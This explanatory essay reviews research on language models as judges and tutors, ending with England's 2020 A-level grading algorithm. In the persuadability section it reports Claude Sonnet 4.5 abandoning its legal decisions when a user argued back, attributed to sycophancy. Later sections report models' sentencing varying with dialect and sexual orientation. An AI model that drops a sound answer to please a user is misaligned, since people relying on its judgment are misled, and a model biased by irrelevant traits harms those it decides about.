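Risk scores only forecast what a defendant will do, but language models can now attempt another part of a judge's job, working out what the law requires. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave models two invented cases that other scholars had already given to US federal judges. In both, the leading models followed the law more closely than the judges did, though Posner and Saran doubt that this would make the models better judges.

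### A war-crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) starts from an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn ran on 31 federal judges. The judges read an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes because he had supported an army that committed them. He argued that the prosecution also had to prove he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes.

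Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that this proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, while others received a ruling that it was essential, which favoured overturning it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Neither man's later behaviour should affect the legal question.

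Posner and Saran ran the case 25 times in each of the four combinations on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. Spamann and Klöhn had also tried it on 91 law students. When the earlier ruling supported the conviction, these shares of each group upheld it:

| | Horvat (sympathetic) | Vuković (unsympathetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 40% | 100% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% |

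The judges' decisions depended heavily on who the defendant was, while those of the students and GPT-4o hardly did. The earlier ruling had no statistically significant effect on the judges, but it did affect the students and GPT-4o. Even when the ruling favoured overturning the conviction, though, GPT-4o upheld it about three quarters of the time, more often than the students did. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards upholding convictions, since appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review.

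No judge mentioned sympathy when explaining a decision. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of what they had decided, a mistake GPT-4o never made.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to consider sympathy, it acknowledged Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed this as irrelevant. The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran think this prompt brought it closer to the judges. But as they describe the result, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, the opposite of what the judges did.

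Posner and Saran also tested newer models. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in late 2025, was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was influenced by both. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a sympathy effect at one of two randomness settings, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that newer models used details missing from the summaries they gave GPT-4o, which couldn't process the whole file. This doesn't fit their own account of the materials, in which the details about the defendant appeared only in documents that GPT-4o received in full.

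### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War-crimes appeals are rare, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, used a more ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker is severely injured while her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow her the full amount, but Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

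Rodgers moved away after the accident, and Parker sued him in his new state, which was Wyoming in some versions of the case and South Dakota in others. A Wyoming judge must apply a rule and use the law of the place where the accident happened. A South Dakota judge must apply a standard and use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both friends lived at the time of the accident. They also varied the accident's location between two places and changed which friend was more sympathetic, through details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer. This made eight versions of the case.

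| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | More sympathetic | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Nebraska | 7 of 13 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Nebraska | 9 of 12 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Kansas | 2 of 11 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Kansas | 4 of 12 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Parker | Kansas | 1 of 3 |
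| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Rodgers | Kansas | 2 of 2 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Parker | Nebraska | 4 of 4 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Rodgers | Nebraska | 3 of 4 |

In the fifth version, for example, Parker sues in Wyoming over an accident in Kansas, and she is the more sympathetic party. Wyoming's rule depends only on where the accident happened, so Kansas law applies and she gets $250,000. A judge who felt sorry for her would choose Nebraska law and award the full $750,000. GPT-5, released in August 2025, chose Kansas in all 25 runs, while two of the three judges chose Nebraska.

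GPT-5 applied the expected law in all 200 runs across the eight versions. The judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges, so the judges' response to Horvat and Vuković did not recur here.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Among the older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50% each. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always chose the state where both friends lived. Because its errors were consistent, running it again would not have revealed them.

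### How wrong the judges were

The 52% figure probably understates how well the judges did. Klerman and Spamann gave 48 of the 61 judges the South Dakota standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that it leads to only one right answer. Judges applying it must also consider where the injury happened, and the materials include reasons not to apply the law of the shared home state. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and Parker's treatment had all taken place there. Under Wyoming's much clearer rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer. GPT-5 still did better, but 13 judges is a small sample.

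Some judges simply made mistakes. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 treated the friends as living in different states, although Rodgers had moved only after the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in more than half of its wrong answers there.

Other judges may have found the cap unjust. If the judges had always given the expected answer, 46% would have applied the cap, but only 31% did. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly chose Nebraska both relied on a "public policy exception" to the rule. The numbers are too small to prove that judges were avoiding the cap, but avoidance would explain the results better than sympathy does. The Kansas Supreme Court later struck down the real cap, in 2019, because it violated the right to a jury trial.

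### Formalists and realists

Formalism means deciding by legal rules and precedent alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences. Legal realists say that morality, policy and experience also shape judges' decisions. Many realists think this is good because it lets judges avoid absurd or cruel results that legislators never intended. According to a Washington Post commentary quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the war-crimes experiment shows either "the manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

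Posner and Saran lean towards the view that judges can be wise to bend a rule. In their first article, they argue that doing so can keep the law acceptable to the public, and that the variety of judges' philosophies may also be valuable. In the second, they warn that if the realists are right, a model's formalism endangers the rule of law. They suspect that this formalism comes from learning from judicial opinions and textbooks, which contain what Posner calls the "official story" of judging and in which judges rarely write that they felt sorry for someone.

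Their main evidence that GPT-4o was the worse judge is that it decided like a student. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment didn't test the skills that students have good reason to be rejected for lacking, such as running a trial or assessing a witness who changes his story. Students can also read a precedent correctly, so deciding like one doesn't show that GPT-4o misread the law. The resemblance was also incomplete, since 63% of the students mentioned policy in their explanations and GPT-4o never did.

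The judges' response to Horvat isn't a good argument for realism either. His work for reconciliation might justify a shorter sentence, but it can't change what the prosecution has to prove. Prejudice about nationality may also have influenced the judges, since Horvat was a Croat and Vuković a Serb. Lord Sumption argues that judges need empathy, but they can have it without letting it decide every legal question.

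The damages cap is a better example for the realists. A judge who thinks an injured woman should be fully compensated is objecting to the law, and would presumably object just as much if she were a drug dealer. The two Wyoming judges also stated their reason openly, so a higher court could have corrected them, whereas someone who loses because a judge silently disliked him has nothing to appeal against. An AI judge that imitated everything human judges do would have to decide for one reason and write down another, which Posner and Saran think no democracy would accept.

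### Cases with the facts already found

Both experiments left out much of what judges do. Researchers wrote most of the car-accident file and adapted the war-crimes case from a real one. The facts were settled in both cases, so nobody had to decide whether Rodgers had been speeding or whether Parker was exaggerating her pain, and nobody heard a witness. The judges had about an hour for the first case and 50 minutes for the second, with no clerks or colleagues to consult. They might have avoided some of their mistakes in a real court.

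The 200 runs of GPT-5 also show only how reliably one model handles one problem, so they aren't equivalent to decisions by 200 judges. Another problem might expose a misunderstanding like GPT-4.1's. The results are therefore good evidence that leading models can apply a clear rule to settled facts, but rather weak evidence about the rest of a judge's work.

### When the better lawyer wins

In harder cases, competent judges disagree about the law itself. A good judge should listen to both sides' arguments without simply rewarding the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how well models do this. They used 15 appeals on which real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case, and 20 model set-ups acted as judges.

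Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if arguments made no difference to a judge, each advocate would win half the time, whichever side had the better case. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, faced the weakest, GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. With the largest commercial models in the test (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) as judges, the range was about 66% to 79%.

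Some of this influence is legitimate, because an advocate may win by finding a better argument. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having a model argue against a copy of itself that had read a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually only slightly. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judging models did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, so people may not be a very reliable guide to which argument deserves to win.

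Human judges also hear lawyers of varying skill. The study didn't measure how much this affects them, so it can't show that models are easier to sway than judges. If AI gave every litigant an equally good advocate, the problem would shrink, but a company would have an advantage if it could pay for a stronger model than its customer could.

Rulings that depend on the order of the arguments are harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties in the opposite order, and the winner changed in 11% to 58% of them, depending on which model judged them. The 58% came from GPT-5-nano, a small model, with almost no reasoning. For the large commercial models, counting Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of its predecessor, the winner changed in 11% to 18% of contests.

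Not all of these reversals show that order mattered, because models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. Without any arguments to read, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 89% of the time. At that rate, two runs of the same question would disagree 11% to 20% of the time. Reversing the order changed its decision in only 11% of contests, so order may not have affected it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more time to reason gave its usual answer 97% of the time but changed its decision in 18% of contests, so order probably did affect it.

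Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reversed its decision in a case 55% to 66% of the time when a user argued for the other side. When it was given the same argument without its earlier answer, it departed from that answer only 11% to 18% of the time. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept to their decisions, but a judge who argues with an AI assistant until it agrees may still learn little about the law.

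### The same question, different answers

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from federal appeals that had divided the judges two to one. They asked each model every question 20 times, with its randomness setting at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model whose randomness they couldn't turn off, did so on 28% of a set of 50.

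These models date from 2024, and the test is strict, since one dissenting answer in 20 counts as instability. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same considerations differently each time, much as the real judges had when they split.

A model's answers may also change between versions. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, she found that the answers were inconsistent over time. This is a problem for judges who use a model like a dictionary, such as the federal judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the claim that this practice makes judging more objective.

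People are inconsistent too. A magistrate in Harris County reached the same outcome in similar bail cases only 76% of the time. GPT-4o also gave the same answer 76% of the time when Posner and Saran repeated all 100 runs of the war-crimes case, but it was given identical papers each time, while the magistrates' cases were only similar.

A court could ask a model the same question 20 times and send the case to a person whenever the answers differed. In a lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes, Posner said that when a case could go either way, he would rather a person tossed the coin than a language model did, because people could then dispute the result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who tossed an actual coin in a custody dispute, and the state's Supreme Court removed him from office.

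### Sentencing

Judges have more discretion in sentencing than in either of Posner and Saran's cases, and disagreement between them matters more. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence. Averaging is a reasonable way to cancel out individual quirks, but if all the judges were too harsh, an equally harsh model would look accurate.

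Consistent sentencing can still be unfair if it depends on details the law treats as irrelevant. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested this with Chinese criminal cases. For GLM-4, a Chinese model, 9 of the 25 details in one category had a statistically significant association with sentence length. The researchers used a loose threshold, at which chance alone would produce two or three. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) gave older models only a statement by the defendant, in either African American English or standard American English. The models had to convict or acquit, or choose between life imprisonment and death, and dialect affected their decisions.

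Bias can harm a group one might not expect. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, a 2026 study of 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six models, found that heterosexual defendants got longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The gap appeared mainly where sexual orientation was relevant to the story, and instructions in the prompt reduced but didn't eliminate it. So although it made no difference to GPT-5's decisions whether Parker was a paramedic, other personal details may affect models' decisions in other kinds of cases.

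The role a model plays also seems to matter. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 leading models act as jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants from their own background and harsher towards those from the opposite one, and their political ideology strongly affected how severe they were. Posner and Saran, who told their models to act as judges, found them mostly impartial, as judges are supposed to be.

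## Do AI tutors teach as well as people?

Researchers can test a tutor more easily than a judge. Lawyers may disagree about which state's law governs a car accident, but a test can show whether a pupil has learned to add fractions. Several teams have therefore compared the test scores of students given an AI tutor with those of students given a person, a textbook or ordinary software, usually assigning the students at random.

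### An early warning from Turkey

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; journal version 2025). Both tutors ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. About fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions each. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

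The classes differed only in how they practised. Some had just their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with guardrails. The researchers gave it the correct solution to every problem and the teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without revealing the answer. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives figures that imply these average scores:

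| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but its students did about the same in the exam as those who had only a textbook, although they believed they had done much better. The students with GPT Base didn't notice they had done worse, so a student's own opinion of an AI tutor is poor evidence that it works.

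GPT Base also made many maths mistakes. When the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes lowered practice scores but had little clear effect on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues therefore blame most of the harm on students using the chatbot as a "crutch", and the students' most common message was "What is the answer?"

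Models have become far more reliable at school maths since 2023, but their errors were a smaller problem than students using them to avoid the work, and a chatbot that is always right makes that even easier.

Students do seem to be avoiding the work of solving problems themselves. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths program, focusing on word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on these problems fell by 31% among high-school students and 27% among college students. Fifth-graders' time showed no detectable change. Both researchers work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, so they have a stake in the findings.

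In the Newsweek article *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Krudy and Miller describe a similar pattern among more than 27,000 Chinese high-school students. Those who used AI spent less time on homework and got better marks for it, but their exam results fell sharply. The falls were concentrated among about 80% of the students, while the rest benefited.

A plain chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, some with AI and some without. Those who had used AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and they kept a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students presumably chose how to use it, so those who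 used it as a tutor may have retained more because they were keener to learn.

### When a teacher checks every message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor with human tutors in five British secondary schools. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 and lasted seven weeks in May and June 2025. Google makes the model and Eedi runs the maths website used in the trial, so both had an interest in a good result.

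Eedi sets short units of multiple-choice questions and helps pupils who get the first question wrong. In the trial, 91 pupils got a hint that someone had written in advance for that mistake. The other 74 got a live text chat with a tutor. The website randomly assigned each chat to have its messages written by a human tutor alone or drafted by LearnLM, a language model trained for teaching.

Each message LearnLM drafted went first to one of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, who could approve it, edit it or write a different one. They were told to revise every draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own. The pupils' screens looked the same in both kinds of chat.

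The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. In another 2%, they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or change an emoji. About 44% of their edits adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 20% changed the tone, for example by greeting a pupil the tutor had helped before. A later review found no harmful content and only five factual errors, though the model had been given the correct explanation.

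| Pupils who | Hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected their mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because it shows whether pupils could use what they had learned on a new topic. LearnLM's advantage there was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The LearnLM team estimates a 93.6% chance that the advantage is real. The true advantage may be larger, because some tutors said they had picked up better questions from LearnLM, which they may have used when tutoring alone.

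The trial compared a teacher working alone with a teacher helped by AI, so it can't show how pupils would have done with LearnLM by itself. If the tutors' edits had been spread randomly across drafts, only about 17% of chats with six drafts would have reached the pupil unedited. The edits probably clustered in the difficult chats, so the true share of unedited chats may be higher, but the difficult chats are also where an unsupervised model would have done worst.

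### An hour of test preparation

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutoring without a supervisor, in a trial of tutoring for the GRE, an exam that many American graduate schools use for admission. The 2,383 adult participants had a median age of 21 and received $50 each. Handshake AI, part of a careers platform for students, ran and funded the study, so it isn't an independent evaluation, although Handshake didn't make any of the models.

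Each participant took a 27-question test in maths or verbal reasoning before an hour's session, and another with new questions afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of 13 AI tutors, a human tutor or no tutor. The AI tutors taught by text chat and the human tutors by video call. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for at least five years. The rest of the participants, who had no tutor, watched videos unrelated to the exam.

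Those with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than the people who watched videos, and those with a human tutor gained about 7 points more. Six points is between one and two more correct answers out of 27.

Finding no significant difference between AI and human tutoring doesn't show that they are equally good. A study with five people in each group would often miss even a fairly large difference. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and calculate a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. They call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent only if the whole range lies inside the margin.

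Northcutt and colleagues set the margin at 0.25 standard deviations of the gains, which is about four percentage points, or one question out of 27. The differences below are the AI tutors' average gain minus the human tutors', in percentage points.

| | Difference | Range (90% confidence) | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.88 | −1.80 to +3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |
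| Combined | −0.58 | −2.18 to +1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |

The margin is generous, because human tutoring added about seven points and a tutor that added only three would have fallen just about within it. The combined result is better than the test required, since the AI tutor is unlikely to fall short by much more than two points. In verbal reasoning, though, the human tutors were probably somewhat better.

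The comparison also rests on few human tutors. There were 2,139 sessions with AI but only 140 with people, and nine people taught each subject. When the researchers grouped the sessions by tutor and made no adjustment for starting scores, neither subject's results passed the equivalence test. The combined result still held when they left out each human tutor in turn.

Price is a stronger point in the AI's favour. Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest model in the study, cost about seven cents a session, while the researchers assumed a human tutor would cost $75 an hour. Gemma also passed the equivalence test on its own. Someone who can't afford a human tutor might reasonably accept slightly worse verbal tutoring from an AI.

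The students took the second test straight after the tutoring, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. No group practised GRE problems alone, so some of the benefit may have come from the practice rather than the conversation. The researchers also dropped 186 sessions, mainly because the student had hardly used the AI. That makes sense for measuring how well an AI teaches people who use it, but a school also has to consider students who hardly use it.

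### Adding people to the software

If software could do everything a tutor does, adding people would bring little benefit. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of adding human tutors at an American middle school with 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8. The software, which the paper calls an AI tutor, was IXL, an adaptive program rather than a language model.

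The pupils used IXL alone in the autumn. In the spring, university students joined them by video twice a week as tutors. The tutors spent about seven and a half minutes a session checking on each pupil who had scored below the median for their grade in the previous year's state test. Pupils at or above the median worked alone unless they asked for help.

The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares pupils who scored just below the median with those who scored just above it. These pupils are probably much alike apart from the kind of help they got, so if progress jumps at the cutoff, the difference in help is the most likely cause. The researchers also allowed for any jump that had existed in the autumn. They found no significant difference at the cutoff between pupils who were visited by a tutor and pupils who had to ask for one.

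The study's better-known comparison covers the 287 pupils near the cutoff. Their growth on a standardised maths test rose from about 1.3 times the national norm in the autumn to about 1.9 times in the spring. Gurung and colleagues report this as a 61% improvement from adding human tutors. Among all the pupils, the improvement was 26%, which could be due to chance.

This part of the study compares the same pupils before and after the tutors arrived, with no group that carried on with IXL alone in the spring, so anything else that changed at the school could explain the gain. Fifth-graders' average score also rose by 13 points between winter and spring, when 4 would have been normal, while sixth-graders' rose by only 3, slightly less than the norm. If the tutors caused the improvement, it is odd that they helped one grade so much more than the other.

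The clearest change was in effort, as pupils near the cutoff spent 25% more time on IXL once the tutors arrived. That fits the argument that children work harder when a person is paying attention, though here too there was no comparison group without tutors.

### Whether pupils use the tutor

Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Sal Khan's organisation launched in 2023, has been tested for much longer. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school, and pupils in those grades who were behind in maths used Khan Academy's exercises with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching and other software.

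The program raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy without any AI. The pupils may therefore have learned from the exercises and gained little or nothing from the AI tutor, although the trial can't separate the two effects.

In its own account of the trial, Khan Academy estimates the figure at 0.14 standard deviations for pupils who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole of the second year. This estimate is too high if pupils who left early kept some of the benefit.

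Oreopoulos and Low could also see what pupils wrote to Khanmigo in the second year. Nearly all pupils (96%) tried it at least once, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised. Although Khanmigo was one click away, the median pupil messaged it in just 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Those who did mostly sent short messages. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions, and 24% were clicks on ready-made prompts. Another 13% were replies like "idk" or demands for the answer, and 9% had nothing to do with maths, such as a request for an essay on the history of pizza. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A bare answer may be a sensible reply to a tutor that keeps asking questions, so the 39% doesn't prove that those pupils weren't thinking.

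Outside the trial, only around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, says in an article on WSB-TV's website, "Students aren’t great at asking questions well." Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to offer help without being asked. An earlier change, which made the chat window open by itself, had no detectable effect on how often the Tennessee pupils wrote to Khanmigo.

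A tutor that steps in after mistakes may do better. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a shorter trial in the same district with more than 6,000 pupils. Some used a maths program with an AI tutor and others the same program without one, so this trial does isolate the AI's effect. Some pupils also had to get three answers in a row right before they could move on.

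Pupils with the AI attempted fewer questions but recovered better from mistakes. A week later, among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right, those with the AI scored about three percentage points higher on a question like the ones they had practised. The result is only marginally significant and comes from a single assignment, but it suggests that an AI tutor can add something to ordinary software when pupils have a reason to use it.

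Younger children have used AI even less. *Access is Not Enough*, by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in grades 1 to 5. The trials included 355 pupils, according to Overdeck Family Foundation. Although the schools had set time aside, nearly half of the children working without a human tutor never used the program. K-12 Dive reports that average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, compared with the 30 that the program's maker recommends. Human support raised engagement by only one to four minutes a week and did not raise reading scores.

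Roee Naim, who runs companies that sell human tutoring, says in *We built the AI study tool every parent wants* (2026) that only about 10% of students used his Israeli company's maths app on their own, even after it gained an AI assistant. When human tutors began assigning exercises from the app, more than half of the students who got assignments completed them. Naim has an obvious interest in showing that human tutors help, and the two figures describe different groups, since students whose tutors set homework are already having lessons. Still, it is plausible that children will do more exercises for someone who will ask about them later.

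AI may also help more when tutors use it than when students do. The National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford programme that promotes tutoring, concludes that the strongest results so far come from AI tools built for human tutors. In one trial that Oreopoulos and Low describe, a language model suggested replies to tutors during their lessons. The share of students who mastered a topic rose by four percentage points, and students of the least experienced tutors gained most.

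The software can be worth buying even if pupils use it little. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of the Khanmigo programme at about $15 per pupil a year. Intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil, and tutoring programmes raise scores by around 0.3 standard deviations on average, roughly four times the gain from Khanmigo. A district with $3,000 could therefore pay for intensive tutoring for one pupil or a year of Khanmigo for two hundred, with a smaller gain for each. Gains can be larger where pupils have less help to begin with. In eleven Ghanaian schools, two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations, according to the same paper.

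### Alpha School

A tutor does only part of a teacher's job. In the Turkish trial a teacher explained each topic before pupils used the AI tutors, and in Tennessee a teacher or specialist ran the sessions. These studies measured test scores, mostly in maths and often within a week. None reported whether pupils came to school more often or were more likely to graduate. Jackson found that good teachers have these effects and that test scores largely miss them. So even if the AI tutors had clearly done better, that would not have shown that a school could do without teachers.

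Alpha School comes closest to replacing teachers with AI. According to Krudy and Miller, it is a network of 46 private schools in the United States where children spend about two hours a day studying academic subjects with AI-supported software. Adults called "guides" motivate them but don't teach in the traditional way, and the rest of the day goes to other activities. The software chooses lessons and tests to suit each child and, according to MacKenzie Price, one of the founders, isn't a chatbot. It sounds more like IXL than Khanmigo.

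Alpha says that its pupils learn twice as fast as children in ordinary classrooms and that it ranks in the top 1% of American schools for achievement. Nobody has independently verified the company's figures. Fees run as high as $75,000, so the children might have done well at any school. Libby Hills, who runs an education research firm and advises the British government on AI in schools, points out that the results cover only part of a school year and that the comparisons adjust only for pupils' scores at the start of the autumn term. Children with the same starting score may still differ in many ways that affect their progress, such as how much help they get at home.

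Even if the figures are right, they don't show that children can learn from software without adults. Alpha still pays adults to get pupils to work, and Khanmigo seems to have lacked that support in Tennessee. Alpha's results might come from the guides, the software, the families or all three, and a comparison of average scores can't separate their effects.

Better evidence may come from public schools. Unbound Academy, a state-funded online charter school in Arizona, already uses Alpha's software, TimeBack, and public schools in Texas are trying it out. If one of these schools had too many applicants and admitted children by lottery, researchers could compare those who got in with those who didn't. The two groups would have equally ambitious parents, so a large difference in their later results would be hard to attribute to anything but the school.

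## Can software grade and rank students fairly?

A wrong grade can do more harm than a tutor's poor explanation, because it can lose a pupil a university place. Grading is the part of teaching most like sentencing, and software already does some of it. In 2020, software briefly did most of the grading for England's school-leavers.

### England's 2020 A-levels

A-levels are the exams, usually taken at 18, that decide most university places in England. In March 2020 the government cancelled them because of COVID-19. It asked Ofqual, the exam regulator, for grades that followed much the same pattern as in earlier years. Ofqual asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that people are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their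 results.

The teachers graded generously. They would have given an A*, the top grade, to 13.9% of entries, compared with 7.7% in 2019. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so accepting every prediction would have penalised pupils whose teachers had been strict.

For most classes, Ofqual therefore ignored the predicted grades and kept only the ranking. It started with the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in the subject over the previous three years. It then adjusted them according to how this year's pupils had done in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, compared with earlier pupils. For each grade:

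share of pupils this year = past share + match rate × (share expected from this year's GCSEs − share expected from earlier pupils' GCSEs)

The match rate is the share of pupils whose GCSE results Ofqual could find. Ofqual worked out this share for this year's class and for the earlier ones, and used the lower figure. It then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's earlier pupils had an A*. This year's pupils had slightly better GCSEs, which raised the share to 7.9%, so the top three of 35 pupils got an A*.

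In a hypothetical school, 60 pupils took physics in the past three years and none got an A*. All of them had middling GCSE results, and in Ofqual's sample table only 0.2% of such pupils get an A*. This year the class has 20 pupils. Nineteen also have middling GCSE results, but one girl's results put her in the top tenth nationally, where 36.1% get an A*. Her teacher ranks her first and predicts an A*. Ofqual can match every pupil to their GCSE results, so the match rate is 1.

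| | Number of A* grades in a class of 20 |
|---|---|
| From the school's past results | 0 |
| Expected from this year's GCSEs | 0.40 |
| Expected from earlier pupils' GCSEs | 0.04 |
| The class's allowance (0 + 0.40 − 0.04) | 0.36 |
| Awarded after rounding | 0 |

The allowance had to reach 0.5 before anyone could get an A*, so she would get an A at best. A final national adjustment moved the grade boundaries slightly and might have raised her to an A*, but it was not based on her work either. If a classmate had equally good GCSEs, the allowance would be 0.72, and whichever of the two the teacher ranked first would get an A*.

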